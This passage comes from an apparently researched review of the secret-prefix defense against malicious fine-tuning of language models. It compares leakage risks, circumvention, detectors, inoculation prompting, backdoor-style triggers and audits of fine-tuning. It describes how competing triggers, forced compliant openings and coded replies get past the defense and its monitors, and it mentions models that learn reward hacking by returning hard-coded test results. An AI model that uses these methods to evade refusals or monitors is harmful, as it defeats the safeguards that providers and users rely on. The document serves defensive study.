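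Reconstructing the prefix from a model's weights is a small threat to any single model, because an ordinary customer doesn't have the weights and someone who does can leave the prefix out. The threat is greater if a provider uses one prefix for many models. If one model's weights leaked, an attacker could try to reconstruct the prefix from them and use it against models the provider still hosts.

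None of these studies of extraction, memorization or reconstruction included the secret-prefix defense. Li and Kim re-tested the defense but did not measure whether the prefix leaks. It is therefore unknown how often a defended model would reveal its prefix, or how much of it.

### What a customer could do with the prefix

Wang and colleagues warn that customers who knew the prefix could use their training data to break its link with safe answers, but they did not test how much protection would be left. (Some attacks don't require knowing the prefix at all.)

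Knowing the prefix is much less useful to a customer once training is over, because the provider's server still adds it to every request and the customer can't remove it. The customer might be able to write messages that make the model disregard the prefix, but there is no evidence either way. To weaken the link between the prefix and safe behavior through training, the customer would need a new fine-tuning job in which the provider uses the same prefix.

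### What the provider can do about leaks

The best precaution is therefore to generate a new random prefix for every fine-tuning job after the customer has uploaded the data, so that the data can't be designed to target it. If the prefix leaks later, it reveals nothing about the next one. This adds little work, because the provider can reuse the same safety examples and has to store only one more string per model.

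No one has published a test of this precaution against an attacker. Wang and colleagues' averages over several random prefixes suggest that the defense doesn't depend on one particular string. Some prefixes may still work less well than others, so a provider would want to test each finished model with its own prefix before deploying it.

If a provider shares one prefix across many jobs, it can search uploaded files for that string. A match would be strong evidence of a leak, since 150 random tokens will not appear by chance. Rejecting the file would confirm to the customer that the string was right, so switching to a new prefix without comment would be safer. This check is also untested, and it might miss disguised or partial copies.

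The provider can't replace an existing model's prefix just by having the server send a different string, because the link between the prefix and safe behavior is in the model's weights. The provider could repeat the fine-tuning from the original model with a new prefix, but that requires the customer's data and the full cost of the job. A short extra round of training with the new prefix might also work and would cost less. No published work has tried either option. Li and Kim's second round of training reused the old prefix, so it did not test replacement.

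Retraining is most urgent for a model whose customer may already have known the prefix when uploading the data. For other models, the provider could wait until the next round of fine-tuning and change the prefix then.

Li and Kim examined leaks in a related method, in which a model's publisher trains it to respond to secret triggers with a secret phrase, as proof of ownership. The triggers produced the phrase every time until an attacker who knew them trained the model further, after which they never did. The publisher therefore has to plant a new trigger after each leak. The attacker had the model's weights, which a fine-tuning customer normally lacks, so the result is only a rough guide to what would happen if a prefix leaked.

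Output filters can make leaks less likely. Serpa and colleagues recommend checking a model's output with software outside the model, and here the provider knows exactly which string to look for. Deciding how much of the string must match is harder. Wang and colleagues' prefix contains ordinary words such as "platform", "cancer" and "algorithms", so a filter that blocked single words would interrupt many harmless answers. A filter that matched only the whole prefix would miss fragments of it and translated or encoded copies.

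Providers can also look for suspicious requests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks each message on its own and then looks for patterns across a session. Against two automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses, the detector kept the leakage score to 0.01 or less for exact copies of the system prompt and 0.09 or less for partial ones. It wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless requests.

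Nayan and colleagues exclude attacks during training and cooperation between accounts, both of which a fine-tuning customer could attempt. They also tested ordinary system prompts rather than a secret safety prefix. No one has published results for their detector, or for any output filter, combined with the secret-prefix defense.

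## How the defense can be circumvented

Even if a provider keeps the prefix secret and adds it to every request, the model can still answer harmful requests, because the customer controls most of the training data, part of every live request and, on some services, the first words of the answer.

### Competing triggers

The defense works best when the prefix is the only strong cue for how to answer a harmful request. A customer who doesn't know the prefix can still create a competing trigger by uploading data that pairs a different pattern with harmful answers. When the customer puts that pattern in a live request, the server adds the prefix, and the model receives both.

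Li and Kim tested this on Llama-2.

| Training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples, no defense | 94.91% |
| 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples | 5.5% |
| The same, plus 11 harmful examples with a competing trigger | 18.86% |
| 111 harmful examples, all with the competing trigger, and 11 safety examples | 26.79% |

(Their main text gives 18.76% for the third row, probably a misprint. The last two rates correspond to 50 and 71 answers out of 265, so the test set may have been slightly smaller than the usual 275.)

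The last two files contain the same number of harmful examples, so the rise from 18.86% to 26.79% must come from the wider use of the competing trigger or from chance. The first rise is harder to interpret because that customer added both a trigger and 11 more harmful examples, and Li and Kim did not test the extra examples without a trigger.

Even 26.79% is far below the undefended rate and much closer to the 34.91% that plain safety mixing achieved without a competing trigger. The attack therefore seems to cancel most of the protection the prefix adds, while much of the safety examples' general effect remains.

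The model has no rule that the provider's prefix should win. In Li and Kim's words, the outcome depends on "statistical dominance, not policy hierarchy". The refusal score from the earlier model, b + wz, shows why. Let y be 1 when the competing trigger is present and 0 when it is not, and let v be the weight that training gives it. The score becomes

b + wz − vy

The safety examples have the prefix but not the competing trigger (z = 1, y = 0), so they push w up. The customer's examples with the competing trigger lack the prefix (z = 0, y = 1), so they push v up. A live attack has both, which gives a score of b + w − v. No training example contains that combination, so training doesn't require w to be larger than v.

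In the last test, the model still refused nearly three-quarters of the harmful requests even though the customer's examples outnumbered the provider's by ten to one, so the outcome does not depend only on how many examples each side supplies. This is probably partly because Llama-2's original safety training had already taught it to refuse such requests.

Training settings also affect the attack success rate. Li and Kim tried five combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes with the same 11 competing examples, and attack success ranged from 12.83% to 33.21%. One extra pass through the data raised it from 18.86% to 33.21%, which is a problem for providers that let customers choose the number of passes. But Li and Kim did not run the new settings without the competing trigger, so some of the variation may come from the defense working better or worse in general.

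Triggers can also interfere with one another by accident. In Li and colleagues' *Backdoor4Good* tests, four helpful triggered behaviors worked nearly as well together as separately on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemma-2-9B, the trigger for a privileged medical mode became much less reliable, while the one for refusal still worked. *Backdoor4Good* concludes that stronger behaviors can suppress weaker ones and calls for explicit priorities between triggers. The refusal result is mildly encouraging, but none of the other triggers was designed to produce harmful answers.

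A provider could try to train the model on the missing combination. In the published method, the safety examples copy the customer's system prompt. If that prompt contains a competing trigger, the copies will too, and the model will train on both triggers followed by a safe answer. The safety example that Li and Kim print has only the provider's prefix, so their results probably don't reflect this precaution. Copying the system prompt would not help against a trigger outside it. More safety examples might also help, but Li and Kim kept the number at 11.

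### Forcing the opening of an answer

Some interfaces let the user write the first words of the model's answer, which the model continues. Developers use this, for example, to keep answers in a fixed format. Li and Kim used it to make the defended Llama-2 start its answers as if it had agreed to help. The attack success rate rose from 5.45% to 94.55%, or 260 of 275 requests, and the harmfulness score rose from 1.23 to 4.72. On AdvBench, the attack success rate rose from 1.35% to 97.12%. The defended model was then about as harmful as one with no defense.

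A model generates each token based on everything before it, including the answer so far. In the safety examples, the answer so far is always safe, so they teach the model to begin and continue a refusal, but not to recover after it has started to comply. The customer's harmful examples contain 100 demonstrations of how to continue after a compliant opening.

Ordinary safety training has a similar weakness. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Later work on other defenses supports this. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), An, Yang and colleagues compared a safety-trained model with a copy whose safeguards they had removed, and found that the two differed most in the early tokens of harmful answers.

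The secret prefix restores the original model's refusals along with their weaknesses. Li and Kim note that the method was never meant to stop this kind of attack. They give no figure for the original Llama-2 under the same attack, so it is unclear whether the defended model is easier to exploit.

The always-obedient examples also taught the model to open with a promise to comply, yet the defense held the attack success rate to 0.36%. In that test the model had to write the opening itself, and the prefix led it to write a refusal instead. A forced opening skips the step where the prefix has most of its effect.

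The simplest fix is to stop users of fine-tuned models from writing the start of the model's answer, or to let them supply only harmless formatting such as an opening bracket. A provider could also add safety examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, and compute the training loss only on the refusal. Li and Kim tested neither measure.

Removing the feature would not prevent other jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals, or attacks that train the model to begin cautiously and then answer anyway. Counting refusal phrases would probably miss such answers. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) includes one attack of this kind among the eight used to test the auditing agent described earlier.

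### Harm hidden in ordinary-looking data

The safety examples pair openly harmful questions with safe answers, and the defense relies on the model treating other harmful requests the same way. Disguised data can weaken this generalization by teaching the model to give harmful answers in a different setting. An and colleagues studied training examples that mix harmful material with useful task data. Two models built to filter unsafe text blocked far fewer of these examples than openly harmful ones.

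In a conditional version of the attack, the model refuses plain harmful requests but answers them when they arrive together with the customer's normal task. With no defense, Llama-2 answered 1.8% of plain harmful requests and 85.5% of those that came with the task. A provider that tested this model only with plain requests would think it was safe. The main tests of the secret prefix also used plain requests, so their low attack success rates are little evidence that the prefix prevents conditional harm.

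An and colleagues' own defense works on individual tokens. It uses two reference models, one with its safety training intact and one whose safety training the researchers deliberately broke. For each token in the customer's answers, let p be the probability that the safe model gives it and n the probability that the unsafe model gives it. With the settings they used, the token's influence on training is approximately

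min(1, 2p / (p + n))

If the two models agree, the result is 1 and the token counts as usual. If the safe model gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the unsafe one gives it 0.5, the result is about 0.04, so the model being trained learns almost nothing from that token. With this method, the model can therefore learn the useful part of an example and little of the harmful part, whereas a filter has to accept or reject the whole example.

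| Model and task | Attack success rate, ordinary fine-tuning | With the token-level defense |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, math | 42.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2, dialog summaries | 77.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 81.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dialog summaries | 83.3% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, math | 91.5% | 42.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, dialog summaries | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama-2, math, conditional | 85.5% | 26.3% |
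| Gemma-3-4B, math, conditional | 91.2% | 19.6% |

The result in the first row is impressive, but in the other rows a good deal of the harm still gets through, especially with dialog summaries. Performance on the customer's task fell only slightly. Llama-2's math score, for instance, dropped from 40.6 to 38.1.

An and colleagues did not include the secret prefix in their comparisons, so it is unclear which method works better on disguised data. A provider could in principle use both, since the token-level method changes how the model learns from the customer's examples and the secret prefix method adds new ones. However, the token-level method requires two reference models and changes to the training code, which a company reselling another provider's fine-tuning could not arrange.

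### Catching planted triggers in live requests

Another approach is to look for triggers when customers use them. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAT, a detector that needs only the model's written output. BEAT attaches each incoming request to a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and checks whether the model still refuses. An ordinary request makes little difference, but one that contains a trigger for harmful behavior makes the model much more likely to answer the probe.

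In symbols, BEAT flags a request x if

D(M(· | p), M(· | p + x)) > ε

Here p is the probe, M(· | p) is the range of answers the model gives to it, D is the distance between two such ranges and ε is a threshold that the provider chooses. BEAT estimates the distance by sampling the first ten words of ten answers to the probe alone and of ten answers to the combined text, then comparing their meanings. Longer samples made detection worse, apparently because refusals show up in the first few words and later words add noise.

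Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, among others. When its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of requests without a trigger, BEAT caught every request with one. On average, it scored a randomly chosen request with a trigger higher than a randomly chosen request without one 99.6% of the time. For triggers that consist of a sentence structure instead of particular words, it did so 93.7% of the time with one probe and 96.5% with three.

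A 5% false alarm rate is high for a live service, because it means 50,000 wrongly flagged requests per million. A provider would probably use BEAT to select requests for a closer look, or set a stricter threshold and accept some misses.

BEAT seems well suited to use alongside the secret prefix. It detects triggers that stop the model from refusing a probe, and a competing trigger strong enough to override the prefix should do that. If the prefix overrides the trigger instead, BEAT may see no change, but then there is no harmful answer to catch. This is a guess, because the main tests did not include a model with a protective prefix. They also did not include the kind of trigger that An and colleagues studied, where the customer's whole task sets off the harmful behavior. BEAT might flag nearly every normal request to that kind of model.

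### Harms that the safety examples leave out

A customer may also ask about a harm that the provider's safety examples don't cover. Li and Kim argue that the defense needs broad and varied safety examples to produce safe answers reliably. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested this by leaving out a category. The standard set used by Wang and colleagues has one safety example for each of the 11 categories in the test.

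The closest evidence is the paper's test of randomly chosen examples. A random draw misses 3.4 categories on average, which contain about 85 of the 275 test requests, but the model failed to refuse only 21 requests. Even if all 21 were in missing categories, it would still have refused about three-quarters of the requests in those categories. Some protection therefore seems to carry over to harms without an example. But this was only one draw, and the paper does not list the categories it missed.

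Having an example for every category may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues had a language model generate safety examples from a sample request in each category, but the model fine-tuned with them still failed to refuse 20.73% of test requests.

Some uses prohibited by the OpenAI policy that Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 for scoring answers have no category, safety example or test requests of their own. These include tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, such as those on immigration. The safety examples are also all short questions in English, so it's unknown how well the protection extends to other languages, coded text or harmful steps within a longer task.

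To test whether the defense protects categories that have no safety example, a researcher could remove one category's example, train the model on the other ten and measure refusals in the missing category, then repeat this for all 11. Until someone runs this test, a provider would be wise to add new examples whenever it discovers a kind of misuse that the current set does not cover.

### What screening, audits and monitoring add

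Data screening takes the fewest resources of any safeguard and is the only one that acts before training. It works well on openly harmful examples. Removing most of them would also help the secret prefix keep the model safe, because the defended Gemma model in the *SafeGrad* tests became less safe as the number of harmful examples rose. Screening can also look for unusual strings that recur next to suspicious answers, which might expose a competing trigger. It is much weaker against disguised data. Egler and colleagues chose attacks whose examples each look harmless, and basic content moderation of the data could not detect them.

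**Audits after training** can find harm that is detectable only by combining clues from the data with tests of the model. Egler and colleagues gave their auditing agent six tools for reading the data, questioning the original and fine-tuned models, and running safety tests. The table shows the share of malicious jobs the agent caught at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| What the agent could do | Malicious jobs caught |
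|---|---|
| Question the models only | 1.4% |
| Run a standard safety test only | 19.4% |
| Read the training data only | 23.1% |
| Use all six tools | 56.2% |

The standard test did poorly because many of the attacks work only on requests in a particular form. An agent that had read the data could work out that form and test for it.

The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it reflects one false alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models. If that rate held in practice and one job in 1,000 were malicious, 10,000 jobs would produce about 100 false alarms and five or six correct alarms. Repeating the audit may help. When Egler and colleagues had another agent review ten separate audits, it caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same two tools.

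A provider that uses the secret prefix would have to adapt the audit slightly. The auditing agent should question the model with the prefix in place, since that is how customers will use it. The agent should also know about the provider's own safety examples, because auditors look for hidden strings linked to a particular behavior.

**Output monitoring** checks the model's answers, so it can catch harm however the customer produced it. It is the only one of the three that could stop a forced opening, which leaves no trace in the training data and may not appear in an audit. It could also cover harms that the safety examples leave out, if the monitor recognizes them. Egler and colleagues left monitoring of live use to later work, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and Kim combined it with the prefix.

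If a monitor blocked 90% of harmful answers, the 18.86% attack success rate with a competing trigger would fall to about 1.9%. This assumes that the monitor catches answers that get past the prefix as often as it catches others. A determined customer would look for harmful answers that the monitor tends to miss. Two of the eight attacks in the audit study, for example, teach the model to reply in code, which a monitor that reads only plain text would miss.

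## Other methods that tie safe behavior to a prompt, and the dispute over hidden triggers

The secret prefix is one of several methods that use text in the prompt to control what a model learns from fine-tuning. They differ in which training examples contain the text and whether it is still in the prompt when people use the model.

| Method | Added text in training | Added text in use |
|---|---|---|
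| Secret prefix | Random tokens, on the provider's safety examples only | The same tokens, on every request |
| Pure Tuning, Safe Testing | None | A written safety prompt |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction to show the unwanted behavior, on examples that show it | None |

### A safety prompt that appears only in use

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) considered a company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data and wants it to stay safe. The company would normally use the same prompt template in training and deployment to keep conditions familiar to the model, but they found that this is bad for safety. Their alternative, "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", leaves the safety prompt out of training and adds it in deployment.

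In their main test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and then sent it 400 direct harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 rated the answer 5 out of 5 for harmfulness, the worst score, so their success rates are not comparable with those measured by checking answers for refusal phrases.

| Llama 2's default safety prompt | Attack success rate | Math accuracy |
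|---|---|---|
| In use, no fine-tuning | 0.00% | 6.52% |
| In training and in use | 18.08% | 33.51% |
| In neither | 11.00% | 33.39% |
| In use only | 1.08% | 30.00% |

Adding the safety prompt only when the model is in use, not during fine-tuning, prevented nearly all the loss of safety and kept most of the gain in math. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cut the attack success rate from 27.00% to 4.50% and lowered the math score by less than one point. Training with one safety prompt and then using a different one still noticeably reduced safety. Lyu and colleagues do not know why the method works, but they suggest that the model can combine a task it learned under one template with the safety rules in another.

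As in the secret-prefix method, the customer's examples here lack the text that the provider adds later. But a safety prompt already means something to the model, while random tokens get their meaning only from the safety examples.

Lyu and colleagues assume that whoever fine-tunes the model is honest, and they did not train on openly harmful data. Their results therefore don't show that a safety prompt alone would withstand a malicious customer. They point out that a provider could add a safety prompt to other defenses, including the secret prefix.

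Some evidence suggests that using the safety prompt only after training could help with disguised requests. When Lyu and colleagues mixed 2,483 safety examples into the math data, attack success on ordinary harmful requests fell to almost zero. But of 100 harmful requests worded like math problems, 12 still succeeded when the safety prompt was present in both training and use, compared with four when it was present only in use. These figures come from a single training run.

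### An instruction to misbehave, in training only

In inoculation prompting, the trainer takes the examples that show an unwanted behavior, adds an instruction asking for that behavior, and removes the instruction when the model is deployed. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, training on them changes the model's general behavior less.

Two groups published the idea in October 2025 in papers with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in a much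 wider range of situations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this wider effect in all three datasets, although the model still learned the narrow behavior.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, compared the technique with Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming answers that cheat by returning the one result a known test expects. All four of their inoculation prompts did better than adding an instruction only when the model was in use, and with two of them the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Inoculation also did better in their tests on biased review scores, false agreement with users and abusive replies, though not with every wording. In one case, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less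 effective.

None of these four tests involved training a model to comply with harmful requests, so they do not show which method better preserves refusals. Wichers and colleagues also contrast inoculation with methods such as the secret prefix, which they say need labels for good and bad outputs. That is true of the provider's own examples, which it has written to be safe, but the provider never has to label the customer's examples.

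Tan and colleagues also tried a meaningless string as the inoculation prompt, and it did not work. It probably failed because it preceded every training example, so nothing in the data linked the insecure code to the string rather than to the task. The secret prefix is also meaningless, but only the provider's examples have it.

In another experiment that fits this explanation, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob." and in capitals after "You are Alice." They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Putting "You are Bob." before those answers kept the model from learning to answer in Spanish in general, about as well as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on capitals. So a model can learn what a prompt means from earlier training examples, but not always reliably.

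A provider would have difficulty inoculating a model against a customer's harmful examples, because the technique works best when the prompt can bring out the unwanted behavior before training, and safety-trained models tend to refuse. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with hate speech in *Inoculation Adapters*. The model would not produce hate speech when given the inoculation prompt, and inoculation then failed to stop the model from learning it.

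Their solution replaces the prompt with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. They train one adapter on the unwanted behavior alone, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns the task. They then discard the first and keep the second. This method suppressed hate speech where prompting had failed. Across nine test setups, the adapters gave the best combinations of suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the margins of error were wide. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a company reselling another provider's fine-tuning could not use it.

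### What remains conditional

Inoculation ties the unwanted behavior to a context more than it removes it. Riché and colleagues found that the behavior could return when a later prompt contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared some of its keywords. They call these accidental triggers "surprising backdoors". Tan and colleagues had seen the same effect when prompts about code brought out general malice without any instruction to be malicious. The basic version of the adapter left fewer and weaker backdoors, while the version that kept the most of the wanted trait left more.

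The secret prefix therefore stops giving full protection when its text is missing, whereas inoculation can fail when text similar to its prompt appears. A malicious customer can write almost anything into a prompt but cannot delete what the provider's server adds, so the secret prefix is better suited to defending against one. Inoculation makes more sense for a developer training its own model on flawed data. Riché and colleagues cite earlier work in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a developer's production reinforcement learning.

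In all of these methods, behavior trained in one context partly carries over to others. Inoculated models show a little of the unwanted behavior even in ordinary use, and the prefixed examples also have some effect on requests without the prefix.

### Triggers as a control interface

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li and colleagues propose triggers as a general way to control models, with safety as one use among several. They describe each trigger by three parts: the trigger T, a test A for whether it is present, and the behavior U that it should produce. If f is the original model, the modified model's answer to an input x is

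U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

In the main tests of the four models and four behaviors described earlier, they used 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without for each behavior. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and behavior, the behavior appeared every time the trigger was present. Both exceptions were on Gemma-2-9B, where the response style appeared 94% of the time and the medical mode 82%. Without the trigger, no behavior appeared more than 4% of the time. Five-token triggers mostly worked about as well as 30-token ones, so the 150 tokens Wang and colleagues chose may be more than some models need.

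In these models, the network learns A from examples, so A can react to the wrong text or weaken, as it sometimes did after further training or when one model had several triggers. The formula looks like a switch in ordinary software, but there A would be a line of code that gives the same result every time.

Li and colleagues attribute the weakening after further training to strong or competing system instructions in the new data. But their code data also differed in subject from the original training data, so the test does not isolate the effect of system instructions. They recommend the approach for services where the owner controls the system prompt, for instance through fixed templates. A fine-tuning service does not meet this condition, because customers write their own system prompts and include them in the training data.

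### The case for distrust

Li and colleagues call triggers a "controllable and auditable" interface. This claim has some merit, because a trigger has a stated purpose and its owner can compare the model's answers to the same request with and without it, which general safety training does not allow. But an owner can only test the triggers it knows about, and Li and colleagues leave to future work the tools that would find unknown triggers or compare a model's triggers with a declared policy. They also describe the behaviors as tamper-resistant, but they tested them only against routine further training, not against deliberate attempts to override them.

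Li and Kim want researchers to stop using the label "positive backdoor" because they think people easily misread it as a promise of safety. They prefer "secret alignment" for any hidden link between a trigger and a behavior, whatever its purpose. This name is not entirely neutral either, since "alignment" usually implies that a model does what its developers want. More importantly, they argue that people should presume such a mechanism is insecure until it has been tested for six properties.

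| Property | Question | What it involves for the secret prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Does the trigger reliably produce the intended behavior? | Refusing harmful requests |
| Harmlessness | Does normal behavior stay intact? | Answering ordinary requests as well as before |
| Persistence | Does the link survive further training? | Repeated fine-tuning by the customer |
| Efficiency | How much data and computation does it take? | Extra training examples |
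| Robustness | Does it withstand changed inputs and deliberate attempts to get around it? | Competing triggers |
| Reliability | What other risks arise in deployment? | Jailbreaks, including forced openings |

Li and Kim connect these properties to the traditional goals of computer security. A mechanism can fail by leaking a secret, letting an attacker override it, or making the service worse for ordinary users.

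The list is sensible but needs adjusting for this defense. Li and Kim define harmlessness as normal performance without the trigger, which suits a trigger that only the owner uses but not one that is part of every request. The list also has no pass marks, so two evaluators could easily use the same six properties and disagree about whether the defense is ready. Li and Kim call the persistence of the secret-prefix defense relatively strong in the paper but moderate in their conference slides. In the slides, they also credit it with "meaningful strengths" in harmlessness, although the paper describes a measurable decline on most general tests.

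### Simple and classification-based associations

Li and Kim expect a trigger's fragility to depend on what the model has to learn. A simple association only requires the model to recall a fixed response, while a classification-based association requires it to classify the input first. They also consider whether the trigger leads to one answer or a class of answers, because a broad class overlaps more with the model's normal behavior.

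They base this on three systems. Instructional Fingerprinting, the proof-of-ownership method described earlier, is the simple case. The secret phrase still appeared every time after ordinary further training, even when Li and Kim first removed the 20% of weights that mattered least. Such a simple association is durable but not secure, because prompts that merely resembled the trigger also produced the phrase, in about half of the tests at moderate similarity and in all of them at the highest.

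SudoLM, which hides specialist knowledge from anyone without a secret key, is the most complex of the three. The model must judge both whether a question concerns restricted knowledge and whether the key is present. In the medical version, the model's accuracy at telling permitted from forbidden questions fell from 93.0% to 71.5% after further training on Alpaca.

Li and Kim place the secret-prefix defense between the other two systems, as a single judgment about whether the prefix is present. This description fits training better than live use, where every request has the prefix and the correct response depends on whether the request is harmful. The model already made that judgment before fine-tuning, so it is probably easier to keep than SudoLM's newly invented boundary, but it is still a second judgment that can go wrong. The scheme is a plausible account of the three systems, but Li and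 Kim developed it with those systems in view, so it needs testing on others before anyone relies on it to predict failures.

### The objections that Li and Kim answer

Some people think that backdoors are inherently malicious and that using them for defense makes attacks seem more acceptable. Li and Kim reply that a neutral name makes it easier to state who the attacker is and to set standards. Their reply does not fully answer the worry, because published work on reliable triggers helps attackers whatever the triggers are called. But attackers had such methods long before anyone proposed defensive ones.

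Others prefer to rely on cryptography and system controls, which can give stronger guarantees than a learned behavior. Li and Kim do not want to replace those controls. They note that people choose triggers because they are cheap and easy to deploy, and they ask for evidence strong enough to support the security claims.

The strength of this objection depends on the task. SudoLM has a good alternative, because a server can check a password with ordinary code and send unauthorized users to a model that never learned the restricted material. But no cryptographic check can establish whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. The realistic alternatives to the secret prefix are data screening and output monitoring, which also make mistakes. The secret-prefix defense is also partly a system control already, since ordinary server code adds the prefix, and only the model's response to it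 is uncertain.

Li and Kim argue that a trigger can do well in a narrow test and still fail under further training or attack, so they disagree with researchers who think good benchmark results are enough in such a fast-moving field. Their results support this, since forcing the opening of an answer removed nearly all of the defense's protection. Their presumption of insecurity seems right for a measure meant to stop malicious customers. *Backdoor4Good* does little to rebut it, because none of its main tests included an attacker.

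### What the customer can check

Both sides of this dispute write mainly from the owner's point of view. A customer's concern is that the provider has changed the training data without saying so. The customer sees only the finished model's answers and cannot directly tell whether the provider added 11 safety examples, 11 advertisements or a harmful backdoor.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system designed to let customers audit fine-tuning without seeing the model's weights. It divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network over a few weight updates. During training, the provider records the data passing between blocks and sends the customer a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if the record does. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks at random. A secure area of the provider's processor,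 which the provider's staff cannot tamper with, recomputes those blocks and reports whether the results match the records.

If the customer checks a share π of the blocks and the provider has altered k of them, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − π)^k

To detect altered training data, the customer only needs to check the blocks where examples enter the network. If the provider had replaced 10% of the examples in a run of 2,048, checking a tenth of those blocks would catch the change 97.8% of the time. Recording the data slowed training by 11% to 36% for two language models with 8 and 14 billion weights, and took more than 130 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 examples.

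An audit like this would also detect the secret-prefix defense. Suppose the provider adds 11 safety examples to a customer's 1,100 and trains for five passes in batches of 12. Training would then consist of about 117 blocks of four updates each, and roughly 45 blocks would contain a safety example. By the formula, checking a tenth of the blocks would reveal the additions about 99% of the time. Jin and colleagues treat any departure from the agreed dataset as misconduct, so a provider that did not disclose its safety examples would look the same as one that was poisoning the data.

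### Disclosing the method but not the prefix

The defense is meant to work even if customers know about it. Wang and colleagues published the method in full and designed the prefix to be impossible to guess, much as a good encryption system stays secure when everything except the key is public. A provider could therefore tell customers that it adds safety examples to their training data and puts a fixed string before every live request. It could also disclose the number of examples, the kinds of request they cover, and the length of the string.

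Honest customers would benefit. An investment firm could see that one safety example declines tailored financial advice and ask the provider to replace it. Customers would also understand why their requests use 150 more tokens than they wrote.

Disclosure carries some risk, because a malicious customer would learn that there is a prefix worth extracting, and a full list of the safety examples would show which harms they leave out. But competing triggers and forced openings work without any knowledge of the prefix, and a determined attacker can read the published paper. Disclosing the categories and number of examples, but not their exact text, seems a reasonable compromise.

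The provider could probably also make the disclosure checkable. Before training, it could give the customer a hash of the file containing its safety examples and the prefix. A random prefix of 150 tokens is far too long to work out from the hash. The secure hardware could then confirm that the training run used the customer's file, the provider's file, and nothing else. Live requests would need a similar arrangement, because AFTUNE also checks that each answer came from the input the customer sent, and the prefix changes that input.

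A hash proves only that the provider did not swap the file later, not that the examples in it are harmless. Checking the examples would require an independent evaluator to read them under a confidentiality agreement, or a program in the secure hardware to inspect them. Jin and colleagues assume that the customer supplies all of the training data, so their system does not yet handle a second, confidential file, and no one has published a version that does.
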